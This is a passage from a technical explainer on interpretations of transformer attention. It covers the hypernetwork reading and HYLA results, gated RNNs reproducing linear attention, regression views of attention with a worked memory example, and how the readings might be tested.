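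To examine the code, Schug and colleagues recorded the final token's attention weight on itself in each head. On the Raven puzzles, codes in the last layer clustered by rule. A simple classifier trained on the codes could predict which rule was required, even in unfamiliar combinations of rules. On the fuzzy logic tasks, a similar classifier could predict the terms in a function.

These results show that the code contains information about the operation, but not that the layer uses the code to build that operation. In a softmax head, the weight a token gives itself is 1 minus its total attention to the other tokens. The code therefore also reflects how much each head attends to the rest of the puzzle, which could differ between rules for other reasons.

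Reducing the model to one head per layer noticeably lowered its accuracy on new combinations of rules. The hypernetwork reading predicts this drop, but it could also have happened because a model with one head per layer can't attend to different places for different purposes in the same layer.

Schug and colleagues also tried to strengthen the mechanism with HYLA, a variant of linear attention. HYLA normalizes the weights across heads instead of across tokens, uses the code a second time to mix the output matrices, and puts a ReLU between the two mixing steps. The table shows scores on new combinations, averaged over three runs. The fuzzy-logic score is the percentage of variance the model predicted, and the Raven score is percentage accuracy.

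| Attention | Fuzzy logic | Raven puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.3 | 56.6 |
| Linear | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| Linear, normalized across heads | 68.9 | 59.0 |
| HYLA without the ReLU | 84.5 | 56.5 |
| HYLA | 81.1 | 69.1 |
| HYLA with softmax across tokens | 71.0 | 38.2 |

"Attention as a Hypernetwork" hypothesized that a more expressive, nonlinear map would help the model combine operations. The Raven results fit this, since removing the ReLU erased the gain. On fuzzy logic, however, HYLA did just as well without the ReLU, so most of its advantage there must have come from using the code twice.

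In language models with 50 million parameters, HYLA did better than linear attention and came close to softmax attention. This suggests that stronger hypernetworks are useful, but it is only indirect evidence that ordinary attention works as a hypernetwork. Schug and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and left open whether large pretrained models have similar codes.

### Building attention out of gates

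If attention is a kind of gating, a network with ordinary gates might be able to reproduce it. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* gives an explicit construction for linear self-attention. The gates in its simplified recurrent network multiply two linear functions of the input, without a sigmoid, so they can take any value. For tokens with d coordinates, the construction works as follows:

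1. The input gate multiplies every coordinate of the value by every coordinate of the key, which gives d² products.
2. A separate neuron accumulates each product over time without forgetting. Together, these neurons hold the fast-weight matrix W.
3. Another d neurons hold the current query and forget it at the next step.
4. The output gate multiplies each entry of W by the matching coordinate of the query, and a final linear layer adds up the results.

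This takes d² + d neurons. If the value matrix is invertible, d(d + 1)/2 + d are enough. Only the product of the query and key matrices affects the output, so the network can make the keys equal to the values and adjust the queries to compensate. This makes W symmetric, so almost half of its entries are redundant.

Training produced this compact version. In the experiment with 100 hidden neurons, tokens had four coordinates, so the formula gives 10 neurons for W and 4 for the query. After training, the researchers could remove 86 neurons without changing the network's function, leaving these 14. The network had to start with about twice the minimum number of neurons for training to reach this solution reliably.

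The size of the construction rises steeply with d. A linear attention head with 64 coordinates has 12,288 parameters across three matrices. The basic construction needs 4,160 neurons and matrices with about 35 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Applying the query directly to the stored products reduces the growth from d⁴ to d³. Attention matrices of low rank also reduce the number of neurons. The paper calls its findings partly "a negative result" because of this growth in size.

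A single LSTM layer can also implement linear attention in principle. Its input gate and candidate content form the products, its cell accumulates them, and its output gate supplies the query. In practice, training didn't produce this solution. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) can't implement linear attention because its update gate mixes old and new content in shares that sum to 1. The gate therefore can't serve as one factor in a product without also changing how much of the old state the GRU keeps. This competition between multipliers stops the GRU from reproducing linear attention, even though softmax attention also has competing multipliers.

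The researchers also trained the simplified network to infer a linear function from 12 examples. It learned to perform one step of gradient descent, the same method that the best single layer of linear attention uses. Its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the exact step. But GRUs did best of the standard architectures compared on this task, so gated networks can also learn from examples without imitating attention.

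### Whether the readings compete

Recent work treats several of these readings as versions of regression. *Test-time regression* (2025) describes a sequence model as fitting a function to the keys and values it has processed. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) summarises the framework by saying that a model memorizes by fitting the function and retrieves by evaluating it at the query. Softmax attention fits a kernel smoother, and linear attention fits a linear map. *Depth Memory* (2026) applies the same idea across a network's layers, with each layer supplying a key and a value.

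A two-item memory shows how the methods differ. It stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with nothing under (0, 1).

| Method | Query (1, 0) | Query (0.6, 0.8) | Query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 3.80 | 3.20 | 2.93 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 4.95 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Linear attention | 6.20 | 5.00 | 1.60 |
| Exact linear regression | 5.00 | 2.00 | −1.25 |

With stored values of 2 and 5, softmax attention always returns something between them. Exact regression recovers both values and can extrapolate beyond them. *FAAST* (2026) writes such a regression as attention with weights that can be negative, and proves that softmax attention is a relaxed version of this kind of retrieval. For the query (0, 1), the weights are −0.75 and 1.25. The negative weight reverses the sign of the value it multiplies, so it isn't a gate in the usual sense, but the calculation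 is still a form of memory lookup.

For ordinary multi-head attention, the readings mostly describe different parts of one formula, Σⱼ Σₕ aₕᵢⱼMₕxⱼ. The gating reading describes a single multiplier, aₕᵢⱼ. The smoothing and memory readings describe the sum over tokens within one head, and the hypernetwork reading describes the sum over heads for one pair of tokens. The fast-weight reading requires moving the query outside the sum, which the softmax prevents. The other readings rearrange the same formula, so measuring the output alone cannot distinguish them.

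These readings can still compete as explanations of what a trained head does. Attention sinks favour the gating reading, because they largely disappeared when Qiu and colleagues added an explicit gate to each head. A kernel smoother can include a sink as an extra data point with a value of zero, which pulls the average towards zero, but this doesn't explain why adding a gate would largely remove the sink.

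Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the odd one out in a list. This fits poorly with the smoothing reading, because the head gives less attention to the cities that most resemble the country in the query. The foreign city could be called "similar" once the query and key matrices have transformed the vectors, but then whatever a head attends to counts as similar, and the word explains as little as "gate" does under its broadest definition.

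Researchers could test the hypernetwork reading by intervention. If the attention weights across heads form a code that specifies an operation, replacing the code for one Raven rule with the code for another should make the layer apply the second rule to the same token. If the replacement only made the output worse, the code would be a by-product of where the heads attend.
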